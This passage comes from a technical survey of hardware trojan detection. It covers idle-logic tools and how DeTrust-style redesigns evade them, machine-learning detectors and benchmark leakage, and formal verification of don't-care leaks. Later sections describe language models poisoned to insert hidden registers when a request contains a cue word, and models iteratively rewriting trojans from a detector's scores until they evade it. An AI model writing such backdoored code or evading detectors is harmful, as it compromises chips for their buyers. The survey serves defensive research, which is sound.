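FANCI needs no test suite, so a dishonest test engineer can't skew its results. Its weakness is that plenty of legitimate logic also has inputs that rarely affect the output. If a circuit checks whether a 32-bit address equals one fixed value, each address bit affects the result in only one case in about two billion. The threshold for flagging a signal therefore determines how many harmless signals an engineer has to examine.

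VeriTrust does need tests. It records which input combinations occurred, lets the output take either value for the rest, and checks whether the circuit still needs each input. If no test fired the trigger in the example, none of the combinations in the last column occurred. The other three columns are identical, so *t*₁ and *t*₂ seem unnecessary and VeriTrust flags them. An attacker cannot avoid this just by rearranging the gates, because the table stays the same. But incomplete tests can also make a legitimate input look unnecessary.

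Both tools found every trojan in the Trust-Hub collection, but nobody had designed those trojans to evade them.

### DeTrust

In 2014 Zhang, Yuan and Xu, who had helped develop VeriTrust, showed that it shared a weakness with FANCI: both tools analysed one block of gates at a time, from one set of flip-flops to the next. DeTrust, their method for redesigning trojans, spreads the trigger over several blocks, so that it takes several clock cycles to detect its condition, and mixes it with the design's normal logic. Within any one block, the trigger's inputs then have about as much influence on the output as ordinary inputs, and the tests show that each one affects that output.

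Zhang and colleagues tested FANCI on five circuits of about 10,000 to 143,000 gates, each with a trojan of fewer than 200 gates. At the threshold FANCI's developers had suggested, 0.001, the tool missed all five trojans because their signals scored around 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold just enough to catch the trojans, FANCI also flagged 31 to 44 percent of the harmless signals, so a reviewer would still have to check much of the design by hand. The rate was highest for the largest circuit, an open-source processor called OpenRISC.

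One evaluation of UCI and VeriTrust used ten trojans from Trust-Hub and earlier papers, rebuilt and inserted into OpenRISC. Five of the processor's 17 tests were used while designing the trojans, and the other 12 were kept to check the result. None of the trojans activated in those 12 tests, and by the end neither tool flagged any part of them. The tools flagged some of the trojans after the first few tests, but at that point they were also flagging far more legitimate logic.

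FANCI and VeriTrust could in principle follow signals through several sets of flip-flops. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, this would lower the score of each trigger input to about 1 in 2⁶³, which FANCI would certainly flag. But the number of clock cycles the trigger spans would be unknown, so the tool would have to try each possibility, and the tables would grow exponentially. Ordinary inputs would also score lower, causing more false positives. In the worst case, the tool would have to examine every state of the circuit.

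Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in practice, the analysis should cover only the most sensitive parts, such as a cryptographic module, and the logic that can influence them. They call how to decide which parts are sensitive an open question.

Other researchers have used machine learning to derive the definition of suspicious circuitry from examples instead of fixing it in advance. In *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, Dai and Yavuz (2021) class the earlier idle-logic tools as heuristics. They look for a more specific kind of trojan, one that relies on states the design never enters in normal operation.

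### Timers and other narrow targets

Sturton and colleagues concluded from UCI's failure that a tool relying only on a test suite cannot fully define malicious behaviour, because a test suite is an incomplete specification. They wanted designers of future detectors to state which class of trojans their tools cover and to justify that choice.

Bomberman, which Trippel, Shin and colleagues published in 2021, covers only triggers that work as timers. A timer does not repeat a value before a reset, and it cannot take every possible value without going off. Bomberman first marks as suspect every group of flip-flops that could hold a count. During simulation, it clears those that repeat a value without a reset or take every possible value. An ordinary data register soon repeats a value, but a 56-bit counter would have taken a million different values after a million cycles and would remain suspect.

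Bomberman detected all six kinds of timer defined by Trippel and colleagues when tested on four real designs, with a false positive rate below 1.2 percent. An engineer still has to check the results, because a legitimate counter that records how long a processor has been running can look the same as a malicious one. Bomberman is not designed to detect triggers that depend on particular data. But without timers, an attacker loses the only trigger that works without anyone sending the chip a signal, which matters if the target is a sealed system or has no network connection.

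*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) instead restricts the type of circuit to blocks such as encryption accelerators, where the result for one input does not depend on earlier or later inputs. The method compares two copies of the same design, so it needs no golden reference. A solver gives both copies the same inputs but can start each from any internal state. It can therefore begin with the trojan already triggered in one copy and dormant in the other, even if the trigger would normally take years. If the copies then behave differently, the solver produces an example for an engineer to inspect. Trojans that run independently of the inputs can escape this comparison, so a separate check lists any signals the comparison did not cover.

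The method found all the sequential trojans in Trust-Hub's accelerators. It does not apply directly to a processor, where two trojan-free copies can give different results for the same instruction because earlier instructions left different values in their registers.

### What evasion costs the attacker

UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust each measure how "idle" circuitry is, and an attacker can make the same measurement. This is easiest with FANCI, whose result depends only on the design, so the attacker can run the tool privately and revise the trojan until it passes. The results of UCI and VeriTrust also depend on the defender's tests, but keeping those tests secret may not help much, since DeTrust's trojans escaped detection under 12 tests that hadn't been used to design them.

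The tools do make the attacker's work harder. To evade UCI, Sturton and colleagues had to rewrite the logic that set the processor's supervisor bit, when attaching a separate circuit would have been simpler. A reviewer may well question a change to such sensitive code. Their trigger also had to use an instruction that appeared in the tests, but never twice in a row. FANCI limits how many trigger inputs an attacker can safely put in one block, so a long trigger needs more blocks and more flip-flops. VeriTrust forces the attacker to entangle the trigger with the design's normal function.

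Zhang and colleagues adapted Sturton's supervisor trojan for OpenRISC. Their version had about 80 lines of code, compared with the 19 that Sturton and colleagues had added to the Leon3, but the processors differ, so this is only a rough measure of the extra work. The trojan was still small, with 184 gates in a processor of 143,000, or 0.13 percent. That is little extra work for a skilled insider who knows which tools the company uses. Any of those tools could still catch an attacker who doesn't know, or who copies an older published trojan without changing it.

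## How well do machine-learning models find trojans, and can they introduce them?

UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust apply fixed criteria, while a machine-learning detector learns its criteria from examples labelled as clean or infected. It can combine dozens of weak clues that nobody would think to write into a rule, but its criteria depend on the trojans in its training data, nearly all of which researchers made themselves.

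### Turning a circuit into numbers

To turn a netlist into numbers that a model can use, researchers usually start by representing it as a graph. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made each gate a point and drew an arrow wherever one gate's output feeds another gate. They described each gate with 36 numbers. Thirteen give its position, such as its number of inputs and its distance from the nearest flip-flop. Sixteen record the type of cell. The other seven, taken from a simulation with random inputs, measure how often signals at the gate change and how rare their less common value is. A classifier such as a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, then learns from labelled gates which combinations of numbers go with trojans.

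A graph neural network (GNN) learns a description of each gate. Every gate starts with a short list of numbers, which may encode only its type. In each round, the network combines the gate's list with those of neighbouring gates, using weights learned in training. After three rounds, a gate's list reflects everything up to three connections away. The network can then classify each gate, or combine all the lists and classify the whole design. Too many rounds make the lists nearly identical, so GNNs usually use only a few. *TrojanLoC* criticises them for covering too little of a large circuit at once.

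Language models can take RTL code as text. They split it into short pieces called tokens and turn each token into a long list of numbers that also reflects the code before it. *TrojanLoC* averages these lists over the whole module and over each line, compresses the averages, and feeds them to a classifier built from decision trees. A simpler method is to ask a chatbot whether the code contains a trojan.

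### Trust-Hub and its repeated circuits

Researchers long had no standard set of infected circuits on which to compare detection methods. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, described a suite built for this purpose and available through Trust-Hub. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, calls Trust-Hub the de facto standard. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) left some Trust-Hub entries out of its classification because they have no payload and so are not complete trojans.

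Trust-Hub also reuses host circuits. For example, several files contain the same serial-port circuit, each with a different trojan. If researchers train a model on some of these files and test it on others, it can do well partly because its training data included the host's normal gates.

Xiao and colleagues measured this effect on 16 netlists built from five host circuits. Of the 49,124 gates, 340 belonged to trojans. They kept the models and settings the same and changed only which gates they held back for testing. In the table, recall is the share of trojan gates the model found, and precision is the share of flagged gates that belonged to trojans. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1, which is low if either is low. XGBoost is another method based on decision trees.

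| Held back for testing | Random forest: recall | Random forest: false positives | Random forest: F1 | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 85% | 0.06% | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole netlist | 57% | 0.11% | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every netlist with the same host | 39% | 0.31% | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Four of the hosts appeared in more than one netlist. All but two of their 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version of the same host, so in the first test the models had already trained on nearly everything in these netlists except the trojan.

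Scores fell for all five hosts. When the host was held out of training, the models found at least 92 percent of the trojan gates in one host but at most 20 percent in another. Xiao and colleagues say that five hosts are too few for a general estimate and that their experiment does not show how a detector would perform on an industrial design.

The seven activity measurements were of little use by themselves. Even in the easiest test, a random forest that used only those measurements had an F1 of 0.215. Harmless logic also has many rare signals, as the MERO experiments showed, so rarity alone does not identify a trojan.

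### Finding the module, the line and the gates

*TrojanLoC* used a much larger dataset, TrojanInS, built from about 4,000 clean designs. GPT-4.1 wrote four infected versions of each design, each with a different kind of harmful effect. The researchers used 17,658 modules for training and 4,407 for testing.

| Detector | F1 for infected modules | F1 for clean modules |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ (GNN on RTL) | 0.31 | 0.23 |
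| TrojanSAINT (GNN on netlists) | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| *TrojanLoC*, best version | 0.99 | 0.96 |

These scores make the models look better than they are because about 80 percent of the modules were infected. A program that labeled every module infected would get an F1 of 0.89 for infected modules, slightly better than TrojanSAINT. *TrojanLoC* is clearly better, but its precision and recall of 0.99 still imply about 35 false alarms among some 880 clean test modules, or 4 percent.

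For individual lines, the best version had an F1 score of 0.89 for trojan lines and 0.96 for clean ones. Both scores count the same mistakes, so together they imply that about a quarter of the test lines belonged to trojans. In King and colleagues' infected processors, the share was about 1 percent or less.

A script removed comments and variable names that revealed the trojans, but GPT-4.1 wrote every trojan, so the classifier may also have learned to detect them partly by recognising GPT-4.1's coding style. The paper does not describe keeping all versions of a design together in either the training set or the test set. If versions of the same design were in both, the scores would have the same problem that Xiao and colleagues found with Trust-Hub.

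Locating a trojan in a netlist is harder because synthesis merges its gates with the surrounding logic. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, compared hand-written rules with a language model, using data from a 2025 contest at the chip-design conference ICCAD. The contest covered ten types of trojan, eight of them from Trust-Hub. The organisers released 30 labelled netlists and tested the entries on 60 others, 20 of which had no trojan.

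The rule-based program, LoRD, has nearly one rule per type of trojan. For example, one type leaks a key through a long chain of flip-flops, so LoRD looks for the longest such chain and then for gates that mix the chain's last bits with other signals. The language model, a small BERT with about 25 million parameters, classified each gate separately, based on the logic up to six levels before it.

LoRD's average F1 for locating trojan gates was 0.957, compared with 0.886 for the top five contest teams and 0.254 for BERT. BERT found 83 percent of the trojan gates, but only 20 percent of the gates it flagged belonged to a trojan. LoRD wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean netlists, while the top five teams wrongly flagged an average of 30 percent.

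But LoRD's developers knew the RTL of all ten types, and the hidden netlists contained only variations of those types. LoRD would miss an eleventh type unless it resembled one of the ten. Some of its rules also assume that the wires of a bus share a name, and a dishonest vendor could easily rename them. BERT scored low partly because it had only 30 netlists to train on, which is very few for a language model.

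### One real alarm in 200

A false positive rate that looks small in a paper can make a detector nearly useless on a full-size chip. Suppose a netlist has a million nets (connections between gates), of which 50 are malicious. A detector with 99 percent sensitivity finds 49.5 of them on average. If it also flags 1 percent of the 999,950 harmless nets, that adds about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

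49.5 ÷ (49.5 + 9,999.5) ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

The random forest in Xiao and colleagues' experiment had a false positive rate below 1 percent. If it performed on this imaginary chip as it did on randomly mixed gates, about one in 15 of its alarms would be real. If it performed as it did on unfamiliar hosts, one in 160 would be real, and it would miss 30 of the 50 malicious nets.

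An engineer can reduce the work by looking for clusters of alarms, since a trojan's nets are usually close together, but an unusual harmless block can produce a cluster too. False alarms can also outnumber real ones when a detector checks whole modules. If one purchased core in a thousand were infected, a detector that wrongly flagged 4 percent of clean cores would raise about 40 false alarms for every infected core.

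### VeriChat and a planted trojan

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Florida chatbot that can produce a demonstration of harm, which is more useful to an engineer than a suspicion score. The chatbot combines a language model with a library of 28,221 articles and open-source tools for synthesis, simulation and formal verification.

One test of VeriChat used a block that performs the byte-substitution step of AES encryption. The trojan in this block waits for three particular bytes in a row, then leaks key bits one at a time through a status output over eight clock cycles. After synthesis, VeriChat reported seven flip-flops that a substitution block does not need. It then wrote a simulation with random inputs, a near match to the trigger and the exact trigger, and the key bits appeared on the status output. Finally, on its third attempt, it wrote a suitable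 formal property requiring that output to stay inactive after the trigger. A solver found a counterexample, which proved the leak.

The same team had planted the trojan and did little to hide it, naming one of its registers "trojan_armed". The trigger bytes were in the code that VeriChat analysed, and both the simulation and the formal property used them. Random simulation would also hit the trigger within hours on average, because it is only as rare as one particular 24-bit value. Saha and colleagues did not test a range of infected and clean designs, so the exercise provides no detection rate or false positive rate.

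A human expert split VeriChat's answers to 40 questions about hardware security into separate factual claims and found 87.73 percent of them correct, so about one in eight was wrong. The next best chatbot scored more than 23 percentage points lower. Such errors matter more when the tools find nothing, because the solver checks only the properties that the language model wrote. When the solver does find a counterexample, an engineer can replay it in a simulator.

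### Trojans that adapt to a detector

Attackers can use language models too. In the earlier GHOST work, language models wrote trojans that the GNN4TJ detector could not find. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TrojanGYM* that GNN4TJ had been trained on just 23 public designs. When they ran it on 14 of the GHOST trojans, it detected none, and on five of them it had not finished after four hours.

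Sreekumar and colleagues then built a stronger detector, trained on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones. It has four networks, one for each type of trojan, and flags a design if any of them does. It detected seven of the 14. The 60 percent in the paper's abstract excludes one type of trojan that the networks could barely tell from clean code. The paper does not report how many clean designs the detector flags, and combining four networks in this way can only increase that number.

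TrojanGYM tests a trojan detector against an attacker who can see its scores. A language model adds a trojan to a design, and TrojanGYM checks that the result compiles and passes a functional test. If the detector flags the trojan, the model receives the detector's scores and tries again, with up to four attempts in total. Sreekumar and colleagues ran 64 cases, combining four language models, four designs and four types of trojan.

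The share of cases that had evaded the detector rose from 12.5 percent after the first attempt to 36 percent after the fourth. With Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model, it rose from 12.5 to 69 percent. Sreekumar and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 64 percent, but that includes the roughly 40 percent of cases in which the model failed to produce code that compiled and passed the test. About 60 percent of the working trojans evaded the detector. An attacker without access to the defender's detector would have to practise on a substitute, and the experiment does not show how well that would work.

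*CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on fitting the trojan to the design. The system gives a language model a map of how data flows through the circuit and a public catalogue of known hardware weaknesses. A person then chooses the weakness and the signal to attack. The researchers generated 15 trojans in five designs, and all of them compiled, survived synthesis and worked when triggered. None activated in up to 100,000 random tests, but this test is easy to pass, since a trojan with a 24-bit trigger would pass it more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers also write that their trojans consistently evade existing detectors, but they give no measured detection rates, and their system does not use feedback from a detector.

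Refusals by language models do not reliably prevent people from using them to introduce trojans. Sreekumar and colleagues used GPT-4 because they expected GPT-5 to refuse, but Thangellamudi and colleagues used GPT-5 and found that some other models blocked the work.

### Code-writing models that add trojans on a cue

A chip company may also unknowingly introduce a trojan by using a language model that someone has tampered with. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) explain in *RTLGuard* that companies may prefer to run a small model on their own computers to keep their designs private. Training one from scratch is expensive, so they may download a model that a third party has adapted for RTL. An attacker who can add examples to its training data can teach it to write normal code for most requests and infected code when a request contains a certain cue.

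Poisoning a small share of a model's training examples is enough to make it add hidden changes to the hardware code it writes. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, poisoned 5 percent of the training examples for three open models. The models then added an extra register in response to about 89 percent of requests that contained a chosen cue, which can be an ordinary word that an engineer might use anyway. With only 1 percent of the examples poisoned, one of the models still did this 46 percent of the time. The register copied the module's inputs but did not affect its outputs, so the infected code still passed its functional tests.

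Yang and colleagues assume that attackers will usually hide the cue in wording that does not affect what the circuit does, such as a request for clean code. Their defence uses a second, small model to shorten each request to its functional requirements. The code-writing model gives every possible next token a score, and the defence calculates these scores twice, once for the full request (*f*) and once for the shortened one (*s*). It then chooses the next token using

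*s* + e^(−*βD*) × (*f* − *s*),

where *D* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores and *β* is normally 1.5. If the scores are similar, *D* is near zero and the result is close to *f*. If a cue makes them very different, the result moves towards *s*.

With this defence, the attack succeeded on 2.16 percent of requests in one benchmark and 1.39 percent in another (although a second table implies 2.6 percent). With the best alternative defences, it succeeded on 24 and 12 percent. On average, the defended models wrote correct code at least as often as models that had never been poisoned.

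Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that no cue can shift the scores by more than 1/(*βe*), or about 0.25, under their defence. The proof assumes that *D* is about as large as the shift that the cue causes, but *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a cue raises the score of just one token out of 32,000, *D* is only 1/179 of that increase. The maximum shift is then about 44, which is too large to be a useful limit. The experiments are better evidence for the defence than the proof, but they only cover cues in non-functional wording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a cue disguised as a genuine requirement could survive the shortening. They also tried replacing the request with just the module's name and its list of inputs and outputs. That stopped every attack, but the share of correct code fell from 46 to 17 percent.

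RTLGuard tries to repair the poisoned model itself. The defender trains a small, trusted teacher model on 5,000 clean examples, then trains the suspect model on clean examples while teaching it to match the teacher's outputs and internal representations. The defender doesn't need to know the cue. The table shows the main results, in percent, with the most effective teacher for each model.

| Model | Attack success: poisoned | Attack success: repaired | Correct code: original | Correct code: poisoned | Correct code: repaired |
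|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 91 | 16 | 32 | 19 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 94 | 18 | 42 | 18 | 44 |
| CodeV-R1 | 68 | 16 | 57 | 29 | 31 |
| Code Llama 13B | 93 | 18 | 36 | 21 | 40 |

Much of the improvement comes from the clean examples, which reduced attack success on the smaller Qwen model from 91 to 30 percent without a teacher. With a teacher and a different fine-tuning technique, DoRA, the same model did better than in the table, with 9 percent attack success and 47 percent correct code. CodeV-R1 was the best of the four at writing RTL before the attack, but it regained little of that ability.

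These results are not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues'. Rezakhani and colleagues poisoned their models much more heavily, infecting 8,000 of 10,000 examples, and the damage to normal performance might well have alerted a buyer. Their trojans were also more varied, so the researchers used another language model to decide whether each piece of code was infected. People who manually checked part of its output agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time.

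After the repairs in the table, about one in six requests meant to trigger the attack still produced infected code. Yang and colleagues recommend their method only as a first layer of defence, followed by functional tests and then formal verification of the generated design.

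## Can formal proof show that a design does nothing extra?

A formal proof covers every input a design could receive, so a rare trigger is not enough to hide a trojan from it. But a solver cannot check the statement "this design contains no trojan", because nothing in a circuit marks a gate as malicious. Engineers have to prove a more precise property instead.

| What the proof establishes | Extra behaviour it rules out | What can remain |
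|---|---|---|
| Listed properties hold | Anything that breaks a listed property | Anything the list does not mention |
| The design equals a complete reference model | Any extra digital behaviour | Leaks through power draw or radiation; circuits that act only when the chip malfunctions |
| Outputs depend only on permitted inputs | Leaks of other data, and interference by it | Wrong results computed from permitted inputs |

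### Properties and reference models

In property checking, an engineer writes a rule, such as "a refused read never returns data", and a program called a model checker looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks it. If the program covers every state the design can reach and finds no such sequence, it has proved the rule. But each extra flip-flop can double the number of states, which Khalid, Abbassi and colleagues (2018) call state-space explosion in *ForASec*. A block with 100 flip-flops can have about 10³⁰ states. Many tools therefore stop after a limited number of cycles, so they can miss a trojan that waits on a longer timer. Even a complete proof, like a simulation, excludes only behaviour that breaks one of the written rules.

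An equivalence checker compares the whole design with a reference. It usually pairs each flip-flop with its counterpart in the reference, then tries to prove that the gates feeding each pair compute the same function. If they do, two designs that start in the same state will always match given the same inputs, so the tool doesn't have to follow a trigger through its full sequence. A trojan's extra flip-flop has no counterpart, and if it can change a paired signal or an output, the comparison fails.

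A proof of full equivalence therefore excludes extra digital behaviour if the reference is complete and free of trojans. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), which presents a graph-based detector for netlists, is more pessimistic about formal verification, arguing that a specification can capture all allowed behaviour only for restricted classes of design. That objection concerns the available references and does not weaken the proof itself.

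The buyer of a core usually lacks such a reference, and even a published standard is incomplete. The AES standard specifies the ciphertext for every key and plaintext, but not what the output wires should carry in the cycles before the ciphertext is ready.

### When "valid" is 0

Suppose a block receives two 8-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and a one-bit signal called "valid". Its specification requires the output to be *a* + *b* when "valid" is 1 but leaves the output unspecified when "valid" is 0.

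| "valid" | Required output | Output of a clean version | Output of an infected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* |
| 0 | Not specified | *a* + *b* | The next eight bits of a secret key |

The infected version sends out a 128-bit key in 16 idle cycles. A solver will correctly prove "if 'valid' is 1, the output is *a* + *b*" for both the clean and infected versions. The trojan also doesn't need a rare trigger. If the block is idle half the time, the trojan is active half the time, so a tool that looks for unused circuitry is unlikely to detect it.

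A don't-care condition is a situation in which a value does not matter. Engineers often leave such conditions open on purpose by writing an X in the RTL, so that the synthesis tool can choose whichever value needs fewer gates. In a talk, Fern (2017) gave other examples, including bus data lines during idle cycles, unused parts of registers, and signals in a processor's floating-point unit while it executes a branch instruction.

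The obvious fix is to require an output of 0 whenever "valid" is 0. This would take about eight gates for this block but could take hundreds on a large bus. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, found that replacing every X with 0 in the control unit of one encryption processor made the unit almost 8 percent larger. Some values are also hard to specify. For example, a memory buffer that nobody has written to yet has no previous value to output.

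An X in the reference design also weakens equivalence checking. Fern built a small circuit with a two-bit control signal and left its output undefined for one of the four settings. The infected version output the key at that setting. A commercial equivalence checker compared the clean RTL with both the infected RTL and an infected netlist, and flagged neither, because an X permits any value, including the key.

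### Which gaps are dangerous?

Most don't-cares are harmless, so a designer can save gates by specifying only the dangerous ones. Fern's test uses two copies of the design that are identical except that one don't-care bit is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If an equivalence checker proves that the copies always give the same outputs, an attacker cannot use that bit to send anything out.

Fern tried this on the encryption processor, which had 538 don't-care bits. Fern had already found by hand a way to use two of them to leak the secret key through an output during a calculation, while the final result stayed correct. The test cleared 231 bits and classed 35 as definitely dangerous, including those two. The other 272 could affect an output only if the processor could enter certain states. A second tool showed that 39 of them were in code that never runs, which left 233 undecided.

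This test needs clean RTL to start from. To check a design that may already be infected, Fern used a list of pairs, each consisting of a signal *x* and a condition *C* under which *x* should mean nothing. For each pair and each output *f*, a solver looks for values that satisfy

*C* and (*f* with *x* = *x*₀) ≠ (*f* with *x* = *x*₁).

If it finds some, *x* can affect the output at a time when it should not.

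Fern used this method on an adder with a bus interface and on a serial-port controller, each containing a trojan that picked up data from the bus during idle cycles. The solver flagged both, one in under a second and the other in under nine, and raised no alarms on the clean versions.

In an earlier demonstration of such a trojan, Fern altered the bus and a memory controller in a system running Linux, which let an ordinary user read data that the administrator had copied between two protected addresses. The change added about 1 percent to the logic in the reprogrammable part of the chip.

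The solver's test depends on the list of pairs, and Fern acknowledges that a complete list may be impossible for a complex design. The test also covers only receivers inside the design. In the "valid" example, it would check whether anything else on the chip responds to the adder's output while "valid" is 0. If that output goes straight to a pin, the receiver is outside the chip and the test would miss it.

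### States that never occur

A designer could in principle fill in every X, but a fully specified circuit still contains don't-cares. For example, two signals derived from the same source may never both be 1, so the circuit's behavior in that case doesn't matter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, built trojans that act only on such an impossible combination. The infected and clean designs behave identically as long as the chip works properly, so an equivalence checker finds no difference between them.

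The attacker then makes the chip malfunction. Hu, Zhang and colleagues put one of these trojans in an AES circuit that ran correctly at 100 MHz on a reprogrammable chip. At that speed, each of the 256 possible values of an output byte appeared about equally often. They raised the clock speed until one of the two signals arrived too late and the supposedly impossible combination occurred. At 232 MHz, the most common value of each of the 16 output bytes was the corresponding byte of the key.

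This attack required control of the chip's clock. In *Design for Assurance*, Hu and colleagues cite later work that caused the timing fault remotely, using circuits that drew heavy power elsewhere on a shared reprogrammable chip.

Synthesis can remove such trojans, since their gates are logically redundant. In 11 benchmark circuits, one high-effort synthesis setting removed every trojan that relied on an impossible combination. But those circuits had no flip-flops. The trojan in the AES circuit stored its two control signals in flip-flops, and most synthesis tools do not check for redundancy across flip-flops.

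Control logic has a similar weakness. A controller with six states needs three bits to record its current state, so two of the eight possible values, 6 and 7, should never occur. An attacker might force one of them by briefly disturbing the supply voltage. The controller then returns to a normal state by what Dai and Yavuz call a don't-care transition, which a trojan can use as its trigger.

Their 2021 method looks for these transitions by symbolic execution, which runs a design with symbols in place of specific inputs and uses a solver to follow each possible branch. The method first runs the design from reset for a set number of cycles and records every state and response. Next, it runs the design for one cycle from every conceivable state and lists the transitions that lead from an unreachable state to a reachable one. Finally, it continues from the end of each of these transitions and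 looks for responses that did not occur in the first run.

Synthesis can create don't-care transitions that the RTL does not have. In an audio-compression circuit with six states, Dai and Yavuz found two such transitions in the RTL but 12 in each of the netlists produced by two synthesis tools. A designer who checked only the RTL would have missed ten possible triggers. The search took under a minute on the RTL, but about one hour on one netlist and more than five hours on the other.

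Dai and Yavuz built a trojan for each of the 12 transitions, and their method detected all of them with no false positives. However, the user must specify which register holds the controller's state and how many cycles to explore, and a mistake in either can hide a trojan. The method also compares only outputs, so it would miss a leak through power draw, and it may not scale from single blocks to a whole chip. In separate work, Dai and Yavuz directed symbolic execution towards suspicious parts of a design. This was on average 445 times faster than existing approaches for triggers based on timing and 27 times faster for triggers based on inputs.

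### Comparing a design with itself

The two-copy method of Duque Antón and colleagues needs no reference model or functional specification, because it checks only that a design's earlier inputs cannot change a later result. It works in four steps:

1. A program traces which flip-flops and outputs the inputs can affect within one clock cycle, which further ones they can affect within two, and so on. This sorts the signals into groups.
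2. A solver gives two copies of the design the same inputs but lets each start in any state. It then tries to prove that the first group of signals is equal in both copies one cycle later.
3. Assuming that the first group is equal, it tries to prove that the second group is equal after another cycle. It continues in this way until there are no new signals.
4. The program lists any flip-flops or outputs that were in none of the groups.

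One of the Trust-Hub trojans flips the last bit of the ciphertext once a counter reaches a certain value. The solver can start one copy of the design with the counter at that value and the other with the counter still below it. The ciphertexts then differ, and the solver reports the starting states that caused the difference.

The method caught 28 trojans in Trust-Hub's encryption circuits. The first proof failed for 23 of them, and a later proof failed for four. Step 4 exposed the last one, a battery-draining trojan that counted encryptions. Many of these trojans leaked keys through power draw or radio signals. The solver does not model either, but it found that the flip-flops producing the leak had different values in the two copies. Each proof took one to three seconds. The clean RSA circuits caused two false alarms, and the clean AES circuits caused none.

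The method assumes that the block is a non-interfering accelerator, but a block that loads a key once and then encrypts many messages is not strictly one. The two copies could start with different keys and cause a false alarm. The engineer can deal with this by telling the solver to assume that the signal in question is equal in both copies. If the engineer by mistake makes this assumption about a signal that belongs to a trojan, it may hide the trojan.

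Trojans with purely combinational triggers need a separate check, and Duque Antón and colleagues left out three of them. Such a trojan reacts only to the current input, so it fires in both copies at once and their outputs still match. In the "valid" example, the method exposes the leak if the adder stores the key internally, because the two copies can then hold different keys. If the key arrives as an input, both copies output the same key bits when "valid" is 0, and the proof succeeds despite the leak.

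Duque Antón and colleagues also extended the method to a serial-port circuit, which has more complex control logic. They detected its trojan but got three false alarms. They left processors to future work.

### Processors

A processor's results do depend on earlier instructions, so processors need a different comparison. Ganesan and Nuthakki split one processor's registers and memory into two halves with the same contents. They run each instruction once on each half and check that the halves still match at the end. A trojan that corrupts only one execution creates a mismatch.

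Here, too, the solver can choose the starting state. If a trojan changes an instruction when a 128-bit counter runs out, the solver can start with the counter one step from the end. But without restrictions, the solver could also start from states the design can never reach, which would cause false alarms, so Ganesan and Nuthakki add constraints that exclude those states.

In tests on two open-source RISC-V processors, the method detected all 156 simulated trojans in the simpler one within five minutes each and all 195 in the more complex one within two hours. The trojans were based on more than 140 papers. From a fixed starting state, the same kind of search detected 15 percent of the trojans in the simpler processor and 9 percent in the more complex one.

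These percentages apply to trojans that change software-visible registers or memory, which a trojan that leaks information through power draw need not do. An instruction that always gives the same wrong result also goes undetected, because both executions produce the same error, but ordinary tests are good at finding such errors.

S²QED, an earlier method that uses two complete copies of a processor, misses more trojans than Ganesan and Nuthakki's method. If a trojan activates when all the general-purpose registers hold the same value, it activates in both copies at the same time and S²QED misses it. Ganesan and Nuthakki's method can detect it because the two executions happen at different times on the same processor.

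Some trojans never affect a result. One such type is an always-active circuit that only drains power. Ponugoti, Srinivasan and Mathure developed a proof method for this type in processors that work on several instructions at once. Their method also needs no reference model.

### Following the secret

Information-flow tracking can prove that certain data never reaches a certain place. It gives every signal an extra bit, called a label, which is 1 if the signal's value could reveal something about the protected data, such as a key. Each gate needs a rule for its output's label. If an AND gate receives a key bit and an ordinary 0, its output is 0 whatever the key bit is, so the output's label is 0. If the ordinary input is 1, the key bit passes through and the output's label is 1.

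In the "valid" example, the engineer would use a solver to try to prove that the label on the adder's output is always 0. The proof would fail because the label becomes 1 when "valid" is 0, which exposes the leak even though nobody specified the output for that case. Information-flow tracking therefore suits don't-care trojans that leak data. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also suggest it for trojans that use impossible combinations, since some forms of it can follow data even through states that never occur in normal operation, but they did not test this.

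The engineer still has to specify which data is secret and where it may go. An encryption circuit's ciphertext depends on the key by design, so a rule against any flow from the key to the output would reject every working encryption circuit. The rule needs an exception for encryption, and a poorly defined exception could let a trojan leak the key without breaking the rule.

Duque Antón and colleagues point out that these methods model particular payloads and miss leaks through physical side channels. Hu and colleagues add in *Design for Assurance* that the methods can also miss a trojan that shuts the chip down, because a shutdown need not move any secret data. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* raises two practical problems with formal methods in general: proofs become computationally demanding on industrial blocks with long sequences of states, and a failed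 proof may leave engineers with a large region of logic to search by hand.

Proof-carrying hardware, which Love, Jin and Makris described in 2012, moves most of the work to the vendor. The buyer and vendor agree on a list of security properties, and the vendor delivers the core with a formal proof that it has them. The buyer then runs a program that checks each step of the proof, which is much easier than finding one. If a dishonest vendor supplies a proof with a false step, the check fails.

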